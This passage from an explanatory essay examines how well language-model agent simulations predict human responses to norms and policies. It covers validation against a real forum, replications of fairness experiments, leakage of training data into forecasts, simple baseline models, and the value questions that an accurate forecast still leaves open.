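Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reexamined the same GPT-4 predictions in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* They counted a prediction as a match if it was reliably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects, but a forecast of "no effect" would have matched 42 of those 58. GPT-4 matched 16 effects that "no effect" missed, while a model that ignored the treatment would be expected to match fewer than two of these. GPT-4 therefore picked up real effects, though most of its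 matches were not evidence of this. Multiplying all its predictions by a common factor greatly reduced their errors, so GPT-4 was better at predicting the relative size of effects than their absolute size.

This supports using models to find promising interventions, which is roughly what Anthis and colleagues recommend. They consider simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies, and rank large policy experiments among the hardest uses. The 70 experiments mostly involved people answering questions alone, whereas a norm system works through people watching, copying and punishing one another over months. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing each part of such a system separately with people. At the lake, researchers could test how fishers respond to a fine, then how they respond to a neighbour who breaks the quota.

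### Comparing a simulation with a real community

Operational validation means comparing a simulation's output with records of the system it represents. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 separate months of the real forum on Voat, a discussion site similar to Reddit. Each run covered 30 simulated days and used Dolphin Mistral 24B as the agents' language model.

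| Average per 30 days | Simulation | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Share of the main network in its central core | 20% | 5% |
| Toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Toxicity of comments (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The match in users and threads is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers set the population's growth and activity using data from the same forum. Nearly all the simulated topics also matched real ones, but the agents had received links that real users had posted. The differences are more informative. Influence was spread over more users in the simulation than on the real forum, and the opening posts were far more hostile and the comments slightly more polite.

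An error of this kind could mislead someone choosing a moderation rule. If total toxicity is the number of messages multiplied by their average toxicity, opening posts account for about a third of it in the simulation but only about a tenth on the real forum. A rule that screens new threads would therefore look about three times as useful in the simulation as it is on the forum. A researcher who checked only the average toxicity of all messages would have missed the problem, because that figure was similar in both, at 0.14 in the simulation and 0.12 on the forum.

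Records of a community without a rule don't show how its members would respond if the rule were introduced. A stronger test would be to calibrate the simulation on data from the months before a real change in moderation, then compare its predictions with what happened in the months after.

Checks against familiar events also affect whether officials use a simulation. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports on an emergency preparedness project in which simulations were most useful when officials could compare the simulated behaviour with something they already knew. Officials who came to trust the simulations in ordinary scenarios then trusted them in new ones. However, a simulation that reproduces an ordinary evacuation correctly may still get an unfamiliar one wrong.

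### Repeating human experiments on norms

Experiments with people provide a cleaner comparison, because the researcher knows what each group experienced. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known fairness study by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. In the original, groups of five students had to agree on a rule for distributing income before they knew whether they would be rich or poor. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

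| Groups | Average income with a guaranteed minimum | Highest possible minimum | No agreement | Total groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 1 | 7 | 34 |
| AI agents, main version | 29 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 4 | 33 |
| US models | 21 | 4 | 6 | 33 |
| Persona in English | 30 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Persona in Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 6 | 34 |
| Persona in Spanish | 17 | 0 | 15 | 34 |

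The agents' favourite principle was the same as the students' in every version, but the share of groups choosing it ranged from 45% to 88%. Groups of Chinese models split almost evenly between two principles, and almost half the groups with Spanish personas reached no agreement. The student result is famous, so the models' training data may have included it.

Deck and colleagues recommend that researchers record each choice they make when turning a human experiment into a simulation, including the model, the persona, the rules of discussion and the procedure. Otherwise a researcher could adjust these choices until the simulation matched the human result and present the match as a success.

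A match may also be too easy to achieve. Shao and colleagues give a quick check that needs only the human result. If b is the human effect, SE its standard error and δ the largest acceptable difference, a forecast of "no effect" passes whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

Suppose a pledge reduced fishing by 0.05 standard deviations among people, with a standard error of 0.02, and the researcher accepts differences of up to 0.10. The left side is 0.083, so a simulation in which the pledge did nothing would pass. A more precise human study would not fix this, because the effect is smaller than the margin. The researcher needs a larger effect or a stricter margin, and a stricter margin requires more human participants. A margin of 0.20 requires at least 136 people in each group, and a margin of 0.10 requires about 540.

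Shao and colleagues applied the check to two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the human effect on three of four measures of what people intended to do, but a prediction of no effect would have matched all four. The information shifted people's beliefs about the norm by 0.351 standard deviations and the model's by only 0.065. The model responded in the right direction, so it would be useful for guessing that the information has some effect. But it would badly understate how much people learn from hearing what others think, which is one of the main ways norms spread.

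### Predicting policies the model has not read about

A past policy makes a good test because its outcome is known, but that outcome may also be in the language model's training data. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date solves this problem. It measured forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, where lower is better. Always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.25. Models scored 0.11 when they could use all their training data, 0.13 when instructed to ignore what came after the date, and 0.26 on events that happened after their training. The later events may have been harder to predict, but the instruction evidently removed little of the advantage from the training data.

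The policy forecasts by Le and colleagues have this problem. A system of several agents scored 0.96 at predicting whether AI bills would pass, well above the 0.86 from the simple rule about federal bills. But 64% of the bills predate the training of the system's models, so the researchers do not treat the result as a controlled forecast.

The same study found that learning from past cases can matter more than model size. After training on policies from before 2024, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.85 at predicting who would gain or lose from later ones. Much larger models that were only prompted scored at least 0.17 lower. A researcher with records of many past fishing rules might therefore do better to train a model on them than to simulate a village.

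Registering predictions before the event avoids leakage altogether. The simulation of support for phasing out combustion engines covers sixteen quarters starting in early 2025, so researchers could compare its later quarters with new surveys. Anthis and colleagues recommend publishing such forecasts in advance, along with forecasts by human experts. To test predictions about a quota, researchers would need several villages that are about to adopt one, since a correct prediction for a single village could be luck.

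### Changing the model and simplifying the method

Running the same comparison on several backbone models and with reworded prompts takes few resources and needs no human data. If fines do better than the alternative on one model and worse on another, the ranking isn't ready for use. In the *PIMMUR* reruns of the fake-news experiment, the gap between the original and corrected versions remained when the prompts were reworded, so it did not depend on one choice of phrase.

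Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Models learn from much of the same text and receive similar training in being helpful, so their simulations could all have too few free-riders. A researcher could report the threshold at which the answer changes, as well as which norm did better. For example, the researcher could report that fines are better if more than a third of villagers would free-ride, a claim that somebody can check in the village.

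That threshold came from a formula with three quantities and no language model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, propose using such simple models before expensive simulations, to find the conditions worth studying. Their own model follows people who each have a personal AI assistant. Neighbours pull a person's values towards their average, and the assistant pulls them back towards the values it learned from the person in the past:

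change from neighbours = w × (neighbours' average − own value)

change from the assistant = α × (assistant's record − own value)

Suppose a fisher's concern for conservation is 0.2, the neighbours' average is 0.6 and the assistant's record is 0. If w is 0.1 and α is 0.2, the neighbours change the fisher's concern by +0.04 and the assistant changes it by −0.04, so it stays at 0.2. The full model also includes chance, learning from experience and sudden changes in the environment. It suggests that an assistant too closely tied to old values can keep people from adapting to new conditions.

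A simple model is also a useful baseline. In two of the studies above, a regression estimated effects better than language models did, and a rule about federal bills outperformed a model that had read the bill. A language-model village should predict human responses better than a few equations do before anyone relies on its extra detail. The final comparison must still be with people, because two models can agree and both be wrong.

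### What a perfect forecast would leave open

Even if the simulation passed every test and forecast the effects of fines exactly, the village would still have to decide how heavily to count their cost, just as the village with two taxes had to weigh equality against achievement. In the example, fines would raise cooperation from 50% to 95% at a cost of 0.30, so they are better if the cost counts for less than 1.5 times its weight in the score. Villagers who count it double, because of the hardship to families who pay, would reject the fines without making a factual mistake.

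The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A quota might double the income of families with large boats and ruin two families with small ones. An accurate forecast would include both results, but whether the gains make up for the losses is a question about fairness.

Asking the simulated villagers to choose the norm doesn't show whether it is a good one either. Deck and colleagues warn against treating agreement with human opinion as proof that a judgement is morally right, since what people prefer is not the same as what they ought to do. If 29 of 33 groups of agents prefer a guaranteed minimum, that is at most a forecast of what people would choose. Actual villagers who vote for a quota also accept it as their own rule, which they don't do when agents vote in a simulation.

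The problem gets harder when a norm changes the values by which people judge it. Villagers who resent a quota might come to value conservation after living with it for ten years. The quota would then be a bad choice by their original values but a good one by their later values. Tomašev and colleagues mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to give weight to a person's past, present and expected future values, but someone must still set the weights. In the researchers' own model, people do well when their values suit the conditions around them. The researchers say this is not a moral standard, because it is sometimes right to resist what a society demands.
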